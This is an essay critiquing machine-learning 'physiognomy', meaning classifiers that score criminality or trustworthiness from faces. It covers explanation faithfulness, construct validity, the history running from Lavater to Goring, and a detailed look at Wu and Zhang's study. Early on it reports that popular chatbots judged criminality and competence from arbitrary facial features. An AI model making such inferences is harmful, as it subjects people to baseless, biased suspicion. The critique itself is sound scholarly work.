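# How explanations lend credibility to AI that claims to read character from faces

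## What a face classifier predicts and what an explanation of it explains

Physiognomy is the ancient practice of inferring character or inner traits from the face or body. People now also do this with machine learning software that takes a photograph of a face and returns a score for criminality, sexual orientation, political leaning, trustworthiness or autism. *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions* (Andrews, Smart and Birhane, 2024) lists sixteen studies that claim to predict hidden traits from faces or other records of outward appearance, and names companies that sell similar products. General-purpose chatbots make such inferences too. *Popular AI models use arbitrary facial features to predict criminality and job performance* (Dolan, 2026) reported a study in which popular models relied on arbitrary facial features to judge whether someone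 was trustworthy, competent or likely to commit a crime.

Most of these are contested traits, meaning that people dispute how to define them, how to measure them, or whether the face has any link to them at all. A system that scores them may come with an explanation, such as a heat map over the face or the phrase "wide jaw". The explanation can make the system look scientifically grounded even if it does nothing to settle these disputes.

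### From photographs to a score

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into categories. To build one, developers collect photographs, attach a category, called a label, to each one, and run a training procedure that adjusts the numbers inside the program until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The trained program gives each new photograph a score, usually between 0 and 1, and the developers choose a threshold above which the score counts as a yes. As Andrews and colleagues put it, such a system simply predicts the judgement of whoever did the labelling.

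An invented case makes this concrete. A company wants to detect dishonesty. It gathers 5,000 police booking photographs and labels them "dishonest", then takes 5,000 staff portraits from corporate websites and labels those "honest". Suppose that nine in ten of the staff are smiling and only one in ten of the people under arrest are, and that the trained classifier has settled on exactly this difference: a face without a smile gets a high dishonesty score, a face with one gets a low score. The smile is then a confound, something that differs between the two groups of photographs but is not the trait itself. (Real collections would also differ in lighting, clothing, background and much else. One confound is enough here.)

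The company tests the classifier on photographs that it kept out of training. Accuracy is the share that the classifier gets right, here 90%. Accuracy can be misleading when one group is much larger than the other. If 95 of every 100 photographs were staff portraits, a program that called everybody honest would be 95% accurate. Researchers therefore often report the AUC ("area under the curve"), which Google's course material for developers explains as the probability that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Given a random booking photograph and a random staff portrait, the dishonesty classifier scores the booking photograph higher 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). The two tie 18% of the time, and a tie counts as half, so the AUC is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90.

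Neither figure shows how the model reaches its scores. For that, the company needs a post hoc explanation, an account of the model's output that a separate method produces after training. One common kind is the saliency map, a heat map of the parts of an image that most affect the output, according to the method used. There are many such methods, and they can disagree. Another kind is the concept explanation, which describes the output using features people have names for. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) defines a concept as a high-level attribute of the data whose meaning a human supplies. For the dishonesty classifier, the saliency map would highlight the mouth, and a concept explanation might read "tight lips".

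### Four questions that run together

Someone who wants to know whether this classifier is any good could be asking any of these:

- Does the model predict the label on new photographs?
- Does the explanation describe what the model computes? This is faithfulness.
- Does the explanation convince people? This is plausibility.
- Does the label measure the trait it is named after? This is construct validity.

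The dishonesty classifier predicts well, and it would keep predicting well on next year's booking photographs and staff portraits. A critic would be wrong to deny this. Andrews and colleagues, who are about as hostile to face reading as anyone in the literature, grant that the studies they review reached high accuracy and that the data contain robust patterns, but they reject the interpretation. A good test score also doesn't show which pattern the model found. Žliobaitė (2026), in *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, points out that models which measure different things can all satisfy the same standard predictive test. For example, a second classifier that ignored the face and used the wall behind it might match the first one's 0.90.

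Faithfulness concerns only the relation between an explanation and the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. The paper is about language software, but its treatment of heat maps also applies to faces. A heat map is a claim about which parts of the input matter, so it can be tested by erasure. Removing the parts marked as most relevant should change the model's decision, while removing the least relevant parts should not. The dishonesty map passes this test, since the classifier can no longer tell the two groups apart when the mouths are blurred, and no score changes when the foreheads are blurred.

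Researchers can rarely confirm that a real map is this faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg think strict faithfulness will probably never be found, since an explanation is an approximation and loses information, and they ask for degrees of faithfulness instead. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis largely devoted to the subject, still treats faithfulness as an open validation problem. The example is therefore generous to the company, because it assumes the best explanation anyone could hope for.

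Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to a person, and a plausible explanation can be entirely unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier whose heat map highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the maps that highlight words and make better decisions as a result, even though none of the maps reflected how the classifier worked. People also cannot judge faithfulness just by looking at an explanation, because they would have to understand the model already, in which case they would not need the explanation.

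The map for the dishonesty classifier only marks a region of the picture. Readers might find it convincing because pressed lips or a missing smile fit most people's folk theories of lying. But any guardedness, contempt or concealment they see in that region is their own interpretation.

Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful to the model, such as one a judge might rely on when weighing a defendant's risk of reoffending. The dishonesty classifier has a different problem, because its explanation is both plausible and faithful.

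### Whether the label measures the trait

The problem is the label, and the tools for examining labels come from the social sciences. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) brought these tools into computer science in *Measurement and Fairness*. They start by comparing height, which a ruler measures more or less directly, with socioeconomic status, which is a construct, an abstraction that researchers must infer from things they can observe, such as income, education and occupation. Choosing these stand-ins requires assumptions that can be wrong. If researchers use income, for example, they will count someone with a fortune but little income as poor.

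Construct validity is the degree to which a label or score measures the thing it is named after. Jacobs and Wallach insist that validity is always a matter of degree and must be supported by several kinds of evidence. One of their main examples is COMPAS, a score that the US justice system uses to rate a defendant's risk of reoffending. Its documentation defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. Some arrests are false and many crimes lead to no arrest, so the score can predict arrests well and still be a poor measure of crime.

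Honesty is harder to measure than crime. Jacobs and Wallach first ask whether a measure captures the substance of the construct, and whether people agree on what the construct is. People could disagree about whether a tactful lie is dishonest, or whether a fraud who believes his own pitch is. The company settled none of this. It labeled people dishonest if the police had photographed them, which includes people arrested for brawling or by mistake, and honest if they had a staff portrait, which liars can have too.

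Jacobs and Wallach also ask whether the scores predict relevant things that weren't used to build the measure, which they distinguish from doing well on held-out data. The company could test, for example, whether people with high scores keep money they find. It has only tested whether the classifier can tell new booking photographs from new staff portraits. Checking the scores against a rival product trained on arrest photographs wouldn't help either, because agreement between measures that nobody has validated gives what Jacobs and Wallach call "a false sense of security".

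Psychologists also ask whether a measure has picked up some other construct by accident, a question they call discriminant validity. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) turns this question into a statistical test. The evaluator names an acceptable stand-in for the target and an "impermissible proxy", which the model should not predict. The model's average error, after calibration, should be larger for the impermissible proxy than for the acceptable stand-in. If it is no larger, the result casts doubt on the claim that the model predicts what its makers intended. For the dishonesty classifier, an obvious impermissible proxy is whether a police camera took the picture. In the company's data, that variable matches the label for every photograph, so the two errors are equal and the classifier fails. Coston notes that the test covers one aspect of validity,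 and only against a proxy that somebody thought to name.

A classifier can predict its label well without predicting character at all. Suppose we knew who in the two collections habitually lies, and suppose liars smile for cameras exactly as often as other people do. The classifier's AUC would still be 0.90 for the label, but it would be 0.5 for lying, which is no better than chance. The model, the photographs and the heat map are the same in both cases.

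Andrews and colleagues examine a 2020 study by Kabir and colleagues that sorted faces into "normal", "drug addicted", "autistic" and "criminal" and reported 89.5% accuracy. Kabir and colleagues do not disclose how they assigned the labels, and Andrews and colleagues think it highly probable that the labels came from web image searches. They note that searching for "autism" mostly returns pictures of people with Down syndrome or other chromosomal disorders, and that every face in the paper's printed sample of "autistic" subjects appeared to belong to someone with such a disorder. A classifier trained on those pictures would learn the visible signs of the disorders. A faithful heat map would then correctly mark real facial features, but those features would have nothing to do with autism. None of the studies that Andrews and colleagues evaluate establishes construct validity.

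The thesis to be tested is that people mistake predictive success, faithfulness and plausibility for construct validity. This mistake leads to legitimation, a gain in scientific or social standing that the evidence does not warrant. There is some reason to expect the mistake from the people who build these systems as well as from their readers. *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025), a study of how data scientists choose what their models should predict, found that they relied heavily on predictive performance to judge whether they had framed a problem well.

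Oh and Jin (2026) generalize the argument in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*. Reliability is how well a model's predictions match outcomes in the world, and faithfulness is how well an explanation matches the model. Neither measures how the phenomenon itself works, so even perfect reliability and faithfulness cannot show that it works as the model does. Showing that requires established theory or experiments on the phenomenon (the philosopher Emily Sullivan calls the lack of such evidence link uncertainty). Oh and Jin argue that explanations are still useful for suggesting hypotheses, which outside evidence can then support or refute. But they are discussing models that at least predict the right outcomes. The dishonesty classifier doesn't do even that, because it predicts which of two kinds of photograph it is shown rather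 than whether someone is dishonest.

Explanations might also help people catch bad classifiers. Someone who knew where the pictures came from might see the heat map highlight the mouth, think of smiling, and realize that the product doesn't read character. We can't tell from the example whether this reaction is more common than being convinced, since we assumed that readers were convinced.

### Why a correlation is a poor reason for suspicion

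Even a police force that doesn't care what the score measures needs it to pick out the right people outside the dataset. The law professor Frank Pasquale questions whether it can in *When Machine Learning Is Facially Invalid* (2018), beginning with the data. Photographs of prisoners show only people whom the authorities caught and jailed, and a high percentage of criminals are never caught. Prison may also age a face, change its habitual expression or leave it with a broken nose, so the features a classifier finds may be results of imprisonment. Pasquale compares this to announcing that one can infer a broken bone from a cast. A researcher may properly say that a classifier sorts the faces in its own dataset, but extending that claim to everybody requires knowing how well the dataset represents everybody, and photographs of prisoners represent the general population badly.

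Pasquale also objects on grounds of justice, and better data would not answer that objection. Nobody has evidence that altering a face alters a person's propensity to crime. If face and crime merely correlate, people come under suspicion for something that they mostly cannot control and that does no harm. If changing a person's face did make them less likely to offend, the state would have a reason to manage faces, which Pasquale finds no better. Suspicion also leads to extra surveillance of people who resemble past prisoners, which repeats the priorities that filled the prisons.

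He accepts "whatever works" as a rule for finding diamonds in a mountain, but not for deciding whom to suspect, because people have a right to a well-reasoned account of why they are under suspicion. Drawing on the legal scholar Kiel Brennan-Marquez, he argues that the authorities owe a suspect a plausible account of their reasons, beyond a statistical one, and that a face-reading system would violate the rule of law even if it were 100% accurate. This seems to be the strongest part of his argument, because improving the classifier would not answer it.

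It also leads Pasquale to call for explainability, both as part of science and as a right of the people these systems classify. The dishonesty classifier complicates that call because the company can offer an explanation. It has a faithful map and a phrase, "tight lips", that sounds like a reason. In Pasquale's legal sense, a plausible account gives real grounds for suspecting a particular person. The map is plausible only in the psychological sense, and an officer reading it may not notice the difference.

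## How face reading has claimed to be a science, from Lavater to machine learning

Face readers have nearly always offered a reason why their method should work, and the reasons have changed more than the practice has. *The Return of Pseudosciences in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recounts that in Babylonia, around 2000 BC, facial features counted as omens of how a life would go. The oldest surviving Greek treatise on face reading, the *Physiognomonics*, dates from the fourth or third century BC, and its author was probably a member of Aristotle's school. The author argues largely from animals. Lions and wild boars are brave and have coarse hair, while deer and sheep are timid and have soft hair, so coarse hair in a man is a sign of courage.

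Aristotle wrote in the *Prior Analytics* that one can infer character from features if one grants that body and soul change together and that each passion has its own bodily sign. Later face readers mostly took both conditions for granted. Elsewhere Aristotle mentions a physiognomist who reduced all faces to those of two or three animals, and whose arguments often persuaded people.

### Lavater's silhouettes

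By the eighteenth century physiognomy had a bad name. Mayer, in *Der französische Lavater*, credits Johann Caspar Lavater, a Swiss pastor, with the first comprehensive attempt to give this supposed superstition an empirical basis. For evidence, Lavater filled four lavish volumes with engravings, including about 150 silhouettes. He thought silhouettes were the least finished kind of portrait but the most truthful about character. *Plate LXXX*, a note on one of his illustrations, describes the craze for silhouettes that followed. Anyone could trace a shadow without knowing how to draw, and people collected and exchanged the results.

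Lavater justified reading character from these outlines by claiming that the visible person faithfully expresses the invisible one. A corollary was that beauty expresses virtue and ugliness expresses vice, which DeCaroli (2006), in *The Greek Profile*, considers the part of the doctrine that lasted. People used the doctrine to judge each other. Robert FitzRoy, captain of the *Beagle*, almost turned Charles Darwin away because he doubted that anyone with such a nose could have enough energy and determination for the voyage. By 1810 Lavater's work had gone through 57 editions in six languages.

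In *Physiognomic Fragments* (1775), Lavater describes three degrees of skill. A "natural" physiognomist judges character correctly from a first impression. A "scientific" one can also name and order the traits the judgement rests on, and a "philosophical" one knows the inner causes of those traits. Face classifiers fit this scheme rather well. A classifier whose scores were right would judge character correctly, as the natural physiognomist does, and a concept explanation such as "tight lips" names a trait, as the scientific physiognomist does. Neither the score nor the explanation gives an inner cause, and Lavater hardly gave any himself, since his book contains no coherent theory.

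Lavater also counted clothes and household goods as evidence, because people choose them. His critic Georg Christoph Lichtenberg defined physiognomy more narrowly in 1778, excluding all temporary signs of emotion. A classifier that relies on smiles would therefore fall outside Lichtenberg's definition.

Hegel objected in 1807 to the rule that the outer expresses the inner. He argued that the two could match only if the inner were as fixed as the outer, but in a living thing the inner is always changing. DeCaroli shows that Hegel still used Lavater's method later, when he discussed the profiles of Greek statues.

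### Lombroso's skulls and Galton's composites

Cesare Lombroso, an Italian army doctor who turned to psychiatry, replaced Lavater's silhouettes with measuring instruments. In his introduction to *Criminal Man, According to the Classification of Cesare Lombroso* (1911), a summary of his work by his daughter Gina, he recalls opening the skull of a man named Villella and finding a hollow at the back, like that of rodents, where he expected a ridge. He immediately concluded that the criminal is an atavism, a throwback to primitive humanity and the lower animals. He thought this explained the enormous jaws, high cheekbones and handle-shaped ears of criminals, as well as their tattoos and idleness. The Greek treatise had also compared people with animals, but Lombroso explained the resemblance by ancestry.

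Lombroso's account of Villella embellished the evidence, describing him as a famous brigand who climbed mountains with a sheep on his shoulders and boasted of his crimes. According to the museum of the University of Pavia, Villella was a farmer whom the authorities suspected of banditry and sentenced three times for theft.

Lombroso measured a great deal. The first edition of *Criminal Man* (1876) opens with the circumferences of criminals' skulls, reproduced in Kaufmann and Vestad's *Biology and Criminology* (2023). He counted 39 of 65 as abnormally small, but he called a skull of 520 millimetres normal and one of 510, only a centimetre less, abnormal. When critics complained that he lacked statistics, he added more tables to later editions. One gives the armpit temperatures of fifteen criminals by type of offence, with only one person in the swindler category. *The Criminal Type*, an 1895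 review of his work on female prisoners, noted that his results often rested on no more than twenty cases. Kaufmann and Vestad also cite the historian Nicole Rafter, who argues that his photographs, maps and drawings of instruments served to assert scientific status.

Atavism could not explain some features, such as facial asymmetry, so Lombroso added epilepsy as a second cause. It is hard to think of a feature that would have counted against his theory once he had two causes to choose from.

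Lombroso applied his theory to punishment and politics. He wanted courts and prisons to base punishment on the offender rather than the offence, with milder penalties for minor offenders. He would have confined people he classed as born criminals for life, sent them to penal colonies or put them to death. He reported that 40% of 45 anarchists examined in Chicago had the facial features of his criminal type. He also claimed that the saints of a revolution were often unusually beautiful, which echoes Lavater's view that virtue makes a face beautiful.

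Francis Galton, the English founder of eugenics, wanted a method that left out the observer's imagination. In *Composite portraits and stereoscopic maps*, a chapter of his memoirs, Galton (1909) recalled that Sir Edmund Du Cane, the inspector of prisons, had asked him to find out which features, if any, went with which kinds of crime. *Composite Portraits* (1879) explains his solution. He hung photographs of convicts on the same two pins so that their eyes lined up, then copied them one after another onto a single plate. If a proper exposure took eighty seconds, he exposed each of eight portraits for ten. Lines that many faces shared came out dark, and individual peculiarities all but vanished. He wrote that the merit of the procedure was its "mechanical precision", and that nobody would doubt at first glance that the result showed a real person.

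The criminal type did not appear in Galton's composites of men convicted of murder, manslaughter and violent robbery. The composites looked better than the men themselves, because the villainous irregularities had cancelled out and left what Galton called their "common humanity". He noted that composites of any group look better than their sitters. Even so, he wrote that the pictures showed "not the criminal, but the man who is liable to fall into crime". Galton was reading this liability into the pictures, which were accurate averages of the photographs and showed nothing of the kind.

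### Goring's comparison groups

Neither man had measured large numbers of convicts and compared them properly with other people. At a congress in Paris in 1889, Lombroso challenged his opponents to compare 100 born criminals, 100 people with criminal tendencies and 100 normal people, and promised to retract if the groups proved identical. The committee never made the comparison. Lombroso-Ferrero (1914), in *Charles Goring's The English Convict*, traces the English study to this challenge. By her account, a prison doctor sympathetic to her father began the study, and Charles Goring, who was not, took it over.

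Goring and his colleagues collected data on 96 traits of more than 3,000 convicts, with help from the statistician Karl Pearson. According to *Pioneers in Criminology XIV* (Driver, 1957), Goring objected more to Lombroso's method than to his findings. He complained that Lombroso relied on impressions instead of the precise measurement that science requires, and that he turned differences of degree into differences of kind by treating unusual values as abnormal. He also complained that other investigators could not reproduce Lombroso's results. To show that impressions are unreliable, Goring compared a composite of thirty imaginative portraits of criminals with a composite of thirty photographs of criminals, and the two looked very different.

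He had too little data on the general population to compare convicts with it on every trait, so he mostly compared convicts with each other, by type of crime, number of convictions and share of their lives spent in prison. He reasoned that if criminality showed in the body, it should show more in habitual offenders than in first offenders. For some traits, he also had data on students at Oxford, at Cambridge and in Scotland, schoolboys, London professors, Scottish asylum patients, German army recruits and the Royal Engineers. He corrected for age, height and intelligence.

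*The English Convict* (1913) concludes that "there is no such thing as a physical criminal type". Only six of the 37 physical traits it examined in convicts had a correlation above 0.15 with type of crime, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The average correlation was 0.107, and chance alone would have given 0.075. In the comparisons with non-convicts, the only significant difference was that convicts had slightly smaller heads than the Royal Engineers. The convicts' mean head index, a measure of head shape, almost matched that of the Oxford students.

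Goring did find one physical difference that held up. Except for fraudsters, convicts were shorter and lighter than other people. He attributed this to selection. Just as policemen are taller than average because the force turns short men away, convicts are smaller partly because weak men find it harder to escape arrest. In his account, convicts' sons then tend to inherit both their fathers' build and their likelihood of conviction. Build was therefore some indication of who was in prison, but not of wickedness.

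Goring still shared some of the older way of thinking. He posited a "criminal diathesis", an inborn tendency present to some degree in everybody, named defective intelligence as the one vital mental factor in crime, and largely dismissed poverty and schooling as causes. Lombroso's daughter replied that if convicts are constitutionally defective, then they are abnormal, and Goring is more Lombrosian than Lombroso. She admitted that Pearson's mathematics had frightened her, but her point about Goring's wording was fair. Both sides could accept the measurements and still disagree about what they meant. Goring had also measured criminality by conviction and imprisonment, which has the same weakness as COMPAS's reliance on arrests.

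### First impressions and the width of a face

Much of twentieth-century psychology instead studied what character people see in faces, whether or not it is there. Janine Willis and Alexander Todorov reported in 2006 that a tenth of a second is enough for people to judge a stranger's face. Goldenfein (2019), in *The Profiling Potential of Computer Vision and the Challenge of Computational Empiricism*, discusses such studies alongside the history of physiognomy and accepts their main lesson, that people rely on faces to navigate everyday life. People also tend to agree about which faces look trustworthy.

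However, a hundred people may all distrust a man with heavy brows because they have absorbed the same stereotype, and their agreement would then be evidence of the stereotype rather than of his character. Christopher Olivola and Todorov tested accuracy in 2010 using more than a million guesses that website visitors had made about strangers from their photographs. The guessers generally did worse than if they had ignored the photographs and relied on how common each characteristic was. This matters for software because developers often use people's ratings as labels.

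Other researchers kept looking for a signal in the face itself, and many focused on the facial width-to-height ratio, which is the distance between the cheekbones divided by the height of the face. Men were supposed to have higher ratios than women because a wide face had evolved as a signal of formidability and aggression. The ratio is easy to measure from a photograph, and researchers have published hundreds of studies on it.

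*A popular facial metric for predicting male aggression fails a major test* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study in *Evolution and Human Behavior* that evaluated nearly 2,000 faces and found no meaningful difference between men and women in the ratio of facial width to height. Absolute facial width distinguished the sexes better. Men are larger on average, and proportions can shift with body size, so researchers who ignored body size could mistake an effect of being larger for a signal. Researchers also had not agreed on how to measure facial height, with some measuring from the upper lip to the brow and others from the chin to the bridge of the nose. For a face 140 millimetres wide, heights of 70 and 115 millimetres would give ratios of 2.0 and 1.2.

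The headline slightly overstates the finding, because comparing men with women does not directly test whether wide-faced men are more aggressive than narrow-faced men. The finding does remove the main reason to expect this, and earlier evidence for the link was already mixed.

### The machine-learning revival

Machine learning revived physiognomy on a larger scale, with classifiers such as Wu and Zhang's for criminality and Wang and Kosinski's for sexual orientation. Safra, Chevallier, Grèzes and Baumard (2020) trained an algorithm to rate the trustworthiness of faces from the positions of facial muscles, then applied it to European portraits from 1500 to 2000. They reported that the ratings rose over time and suggested that social trust had risen too, alongside democracy and a decline in violence.

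Spanton and Guest (2022), in *Measuring Trustworthiness or Automating Physiognomy*, criticise each step of this argument. The algorithm learned from people's ratings of computer-generated white faces. On real faces, its scores had a correlation of only 0.22 with human judgements, so the two share about 5% of their variation. Even if it had matched the raters perfectly, it would have measured only how trustworthy a sitter looks to modern, mostly Western people. The sitters were mainly rich white men, who were a poor sample of Europe's population. The statistics also did not support the historical claim, because the scores' association with democratic values was not significant in one set of portraits and was no longer significant in the other after adjusting for the passage of time.

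Safra and colleagues later added a note to their online materials saying that the algorithm rates only perceived trustworthiness. If so, the study might still show something about how sitters wished to appear, which is a reasonable subject for art history, but the published claim about social trust would have to be dropped. *Nature Communications*, which published the study, attached an editor's note within eight days. The Debrief's *No, Machine Learning Can't Predict Trustworthiness Based on Faces* reported that the journal was still reviewing the study almost two years later.

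Luke Stark and Jevan Hutson named the genre in *Physiognomic Artificial Intelligence* (2021). In a passage quoted in *Teaching students to stay away from Physiognomic AI* (2021), a blog post by an engineering lecturer, they argue that the statistical methods behind machine learning fail, as phrenology and physiognomy did, when people use them to extrapolate subjective characteristics from physical features. This looks right as a claim about inferring the characteristics themselves, rather than predicting the labels.

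The revival mostly lacks a theory. Goldenfein observes that no stable, accepted physiognomic theory has ever emerged, and thinks this absence allows the experiments to continue. Lombroso had to defend his theory of atavism, whereas a developer can point to a test score and say that the data are enough. Andrews (2025), in *The Immortal Science of ML*, calls this the theory-free ideal and argues that it is an illusion, because no method of induction can begin without conceptual assumptions. In face reading, labeling one folder of photographs "criminal" is such an assumption.

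Flukes are also harder to spot without a theory that predicts which personality factors the software should detect. According to a McGill University article on the critique by Andrews, Smart and Birhane, software tested on 18 personality factors in small sets of photographs will beat chance on a couple of them. Under the usual 5% threshold for significance, 18 independent tests have a 60% chance of producing at least one false success.

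### Weak signals and the charge of pseudoscience

Some researchers think the critics have dismissed too much. Jeffrey Valla, Stephen Ceci and Wendy Williams argued in 2011 that even a still face may be informative, and cited several studies in which people judged strangers accurately from their looks. They reject the old biological theory of born criminals, but argue that quick judgements of strangers would have helped our ancestors to survive, and that such a capacity would be surprising if faces carried no information. Their sharpest criticism is that people conclude that appearance does not matter because they believe it ought not to.

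They could add that the claim is modest. A face may bear traces of illness, hard living or years of being treated as a thug, and a correlation can be real but far too weak to judge anyone by, as with Goring's finding that convicts were shorter than other people.

Critics should probably grant most of this. Nobody has shown that faces and conduct are entirely uncorrelated, and it would be strange if they were. But a real correlation proves little by itself. The height of Goring's convicts was a real signal, and the best explanation for it involved class and the ability to run from the police. The evolutionary argument is also weaker than it looks, because a habit of distrusting strangers on sight could have been useful even if it was usually wrong, provided that misplaced trust did more harm than misplaced suspicion.

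Andrews and colleagues use the word "pseudoscience" for a systematic misuse of scientific tools, and argue that the bad science and the social harm often have the same causes and remedies. The word does not mean that practitioners are frauds or that they fail to measure things. Lombroso, for example, measured tirelessly. Nor does resemblance to a discredited practice refute a study. Spanton and Guest print a portrait that the algorithm rated untrustworthy beside drawings from an old physiognomy manual, and they recall the Nazis' use of the doctrine. These parallels are a good reason for alarm about how people might use such an algorithm, but it is the low correlation and the muddled construct that count against the finding.

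Used this way, the charge of pseudoscience concerns how people support a claim, which was also Goring's concern. But his particular complaints are no longer enough to decide the question, because a modern classifier measures pixels precisely and another laboratory with the same photographs can usually reproduce its accuracy. Anyone who wants to call it pseudoscience today has to find fault with the labels, the choice of photographs or its makers' explanation of the result.

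## How a classifier can seem to detect criminality

In November 2016 two engineering researchers, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, posted a paper online reporting that software could tell criminals from other men by their faces about 90% of the time. Although they took many precautions and most of their steps look reasonable individually, the figure is very weak evidence about criminality, partly because of how they collected the photographs.

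### Two labels from two sources

A developer who wants to detect criminality first has to decide who counts as a criminal. Wu and Zhang left this to the Chinese authorities. The ministry of public security and several provincial police departments had published wanted notices for 330 of the 730 men in the study's criminal group, and a city police department supplied photographs of the other 400 under a confidentiality agreement. According to Calling Bullshit's *Criminal machine learning*, a case study from a university course on misleading claims, the paper elsewhere describes all 730 men as convicts. The label therefore records a conviction, or perhaps only a wanted notice, and reflects what a man did only indirectly.

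The non-criminal group had 1,126 men, whose portraits a program had gathered from the web. They included waiters, taxi drivers, doctors and professors, and about half had university degrees. All 1,856 men in the two groups were Chinese and between 18 and 55, with no facial hair or scars.

So every photograph labeled criminal came from the police, directly or through published notices, and every photograph labeled non-criminal came from websites. Any difference between police photographs and website portraits is therefore a confound. Wu and Zhang knew of this danger, so they cropped each picture to the face and upper neck, shrank it to 80 by 80 pixels, removed the color and evened out the brightness.

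### Four classifiers and three checks

Wu and Zhang trained four kinds of classifier. Logistic regression adds up weighted facial features into a score. The nearest-neighbor method gives a face the label of the faces most like it, and a support vector machine fits a boundary between the two groups. A convolutional neural network learns its own visual features from the pixels. Wu and Zhang split the photographs into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested on every part.

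| Classifier | AUC |
|---|---|
| Convolutional neural network | 0.954 |
| Support vector machine | 0.930 |
| Nearest neighbors | 0.884 |
| Logistic regression | 0.867 |

The neural network's accuracy was 89.5%. A program that labeled everybody innocent would have scored 61% on the same collection, so the classifiers had certainly found some difference between the two groups of photographs. But the photographs in each test came from the same two sources as the photographs in training. Testing on unseen pictures can reveal that a classifier has only memorized individual faces, but not that it has learned to recognize police photographs, because that skill works just as well on the test.

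In one of their further checks, Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and trained the classifier again, and accuracy fell to 48%. They correctly concluded that the original result reflected a real difference between the two sets of photographs. However, shuffling the labels breaks their connection with the source of the photographs as well as with crime, so a classifier that relied entirely on the source would also have passed this check.

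Wu and Zhang also tested whether the classifiers were relying on traces that cameras can leave in an image, too faint for people to see. They added random grain to mask these traces. The neural network's accuracy dropped to 76.9% at the heaviest setting, so it had been relying on fine detail of some kind. The three simpler classifiers, when they worked only from landmarks such as the corners of the eyes and mouth, fell from 79–84% to 77–79%. This is decent evidence that camera traces didn't account for all of the classifiers' accuracy. But grain doesn't hide expressions, so the classifiers could still have been detecting smiles, which move the corners of the mouth.

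The researchers also photographed ten students four times each in different surroundings, and the classifiers gave consistent answers more than 83% of the time. This tested whether the scores were stable, but a classifier can give the same wrong answer every time.

### A curved lip or a missing smile

Wu and Zhang then looked for the features that distinguished the criminal group. A feature-selection method marked the most useful areas of the face in red, and from these they derived three measurements. On average, the men in the criminal group had a more curved upper lip, a smaller angle between the lines from the tip of the nose to the corners of the mouth, and inner eye corners that were 5.6% closer together. The paper gives the difference as 23.4% for the lip and 19.6% for the angle, but its table of averages has these two figures swapped.

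Calling Bullshit invites readers to smile at a mirror and watch the corners of the mouth spread and the upper lip straighten. These changes would produce both of the differences at the mouth. A man posing for his company's website has much more reason to look friendly than a man sitting for an identity photograph. In the six sample faces that the paper prints, the three criminals frown or scowl and the other three smile faintly. Six faces is a small sample, but Wu and Zhang also published average faces for each group. They described these as hardly distinguishable, but Calling Bullshit points out the same frown and smile in them.

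*Physiognomy's New Clothes*, by Agüera y Arcas, Mitchell and Todorov, places Wu and Zhang's paper in the history of physiognomy and argues that their models are deeply flawed. A later chapter, *Physiognomy in the Age of AI* (2023), examines the paper again, alongside Wang and Kosinski's work on sexual orientation. Todorov, whose research on first impressions Wu and Zhang had cited in support, pointed out in Scientific American's *Can We Read a Person's Character from Facial Images?* that the criminals and non-criminals in the sample had different expressions, and that the criminals wore T-shirts while the others wore suits. A powerful algorithm would easily pick up such differences.

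Wu and Zhang answered Calling Bullshit in a long letter. They wrote that they had controlled for obvious expressions such as smiles but not for fainter ones, and that the non-criminal faces looked relaxed rather than smiling to them and their students. They suggested that culture might explain the disagreement. They may be right about the faces, but they still concede the main point, because looking relaxed in front of a camera is also temporary and depends on who is taking the picture and why.

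They had a better answer about clothing. They had cropped the pictures to the face before training, so the classifiers could not have relied on the suits. But the collars reminded them that they had been unable to control for the men's social and economic position. They apologized to readers for this and guessed that accuracy would drop if they could control for it.

Smiling does not explain all of the classifier's results. It has no obvious effect on the distance between the eyes, though Todorov notes that camera distance and slight tilts of the head also distort such measurements. No critic has had the full set of photographs, so nobody can say how much of the 90% accuracy comes from expression. But the burden of proof lies with Wu and Zhang, and their data cannot separate features of criminals' faces from features of police photographs.

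Wu and Zhang took the lip and angle measurements in the classifier's explanation for anatomy. Their critics considered where the photographs came from and recognized the same measurements as signs of a facial expression. A reader could not have told which it was from the measurements alone.

The letter also describes a different project from the paper. The paper, a preprint that Wu and Zhang posted without peer review, concludes that face classifiers can make reliable inferences about criminality. A later version keeps that conclusion and adds a preface protesting that critics misrepresented their motives. In the letter, they say they only wanted to know whether machines could learn humanlike first impressions of strangers. Safra and colleagues similarly retreated from trustworthiness to perceived trustworthiness. But a classifier can only learn people's impressions from a record of those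 impressions, and Wu and Zhang had trained theirs on police files instead of such a record.

### Faces that attract convictions

Even if Wu and Zhang had photographed everyone with the same camera and the same blank expression, the label "criminal" would still be a problem, because people who can see the defendant's face help decide who gets it. Privacy International's *Chinese researchers claim AI can spot criminal faces* reports that criminologists warned that the data contained many judgements by police, prosecutors and courts, and that prejudices about what criminals look like could have influenced those judgements.

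There is good evidence that faces sway legal judgements. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) gave an algorithm only the pixels of defendants' mug shots, and it accounted for up to half of the predictable variation in judges' decisions about whom to jail. *Calling Bullshit* suggests that Wu and Zhang's classifier may likewise have learned which faces are "convictable". If so, its accuracy would reflect a real relation between faces and convictions, and would measure the bias that Wu and Zhang believed they had removed by using a computer. Wu and Zhang admit in their letter that treating convictions as the truth about who is a criminal was "a serious oversight".

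### Mug shots against research portraits

*The "Criminality from Face" Illusion* (Bowyer, King and colleagues, 2020) examines another study with the same design. Hashemi and Hall reported in a peer-reviewed journal that a neural network trained on 10,000 pictures had reached 97% accuracy. The 5,000 pictures of "criminals" were mug shots from a collection held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), while the 5,000 pictures of "non-criminals" came from five other collections of face images.

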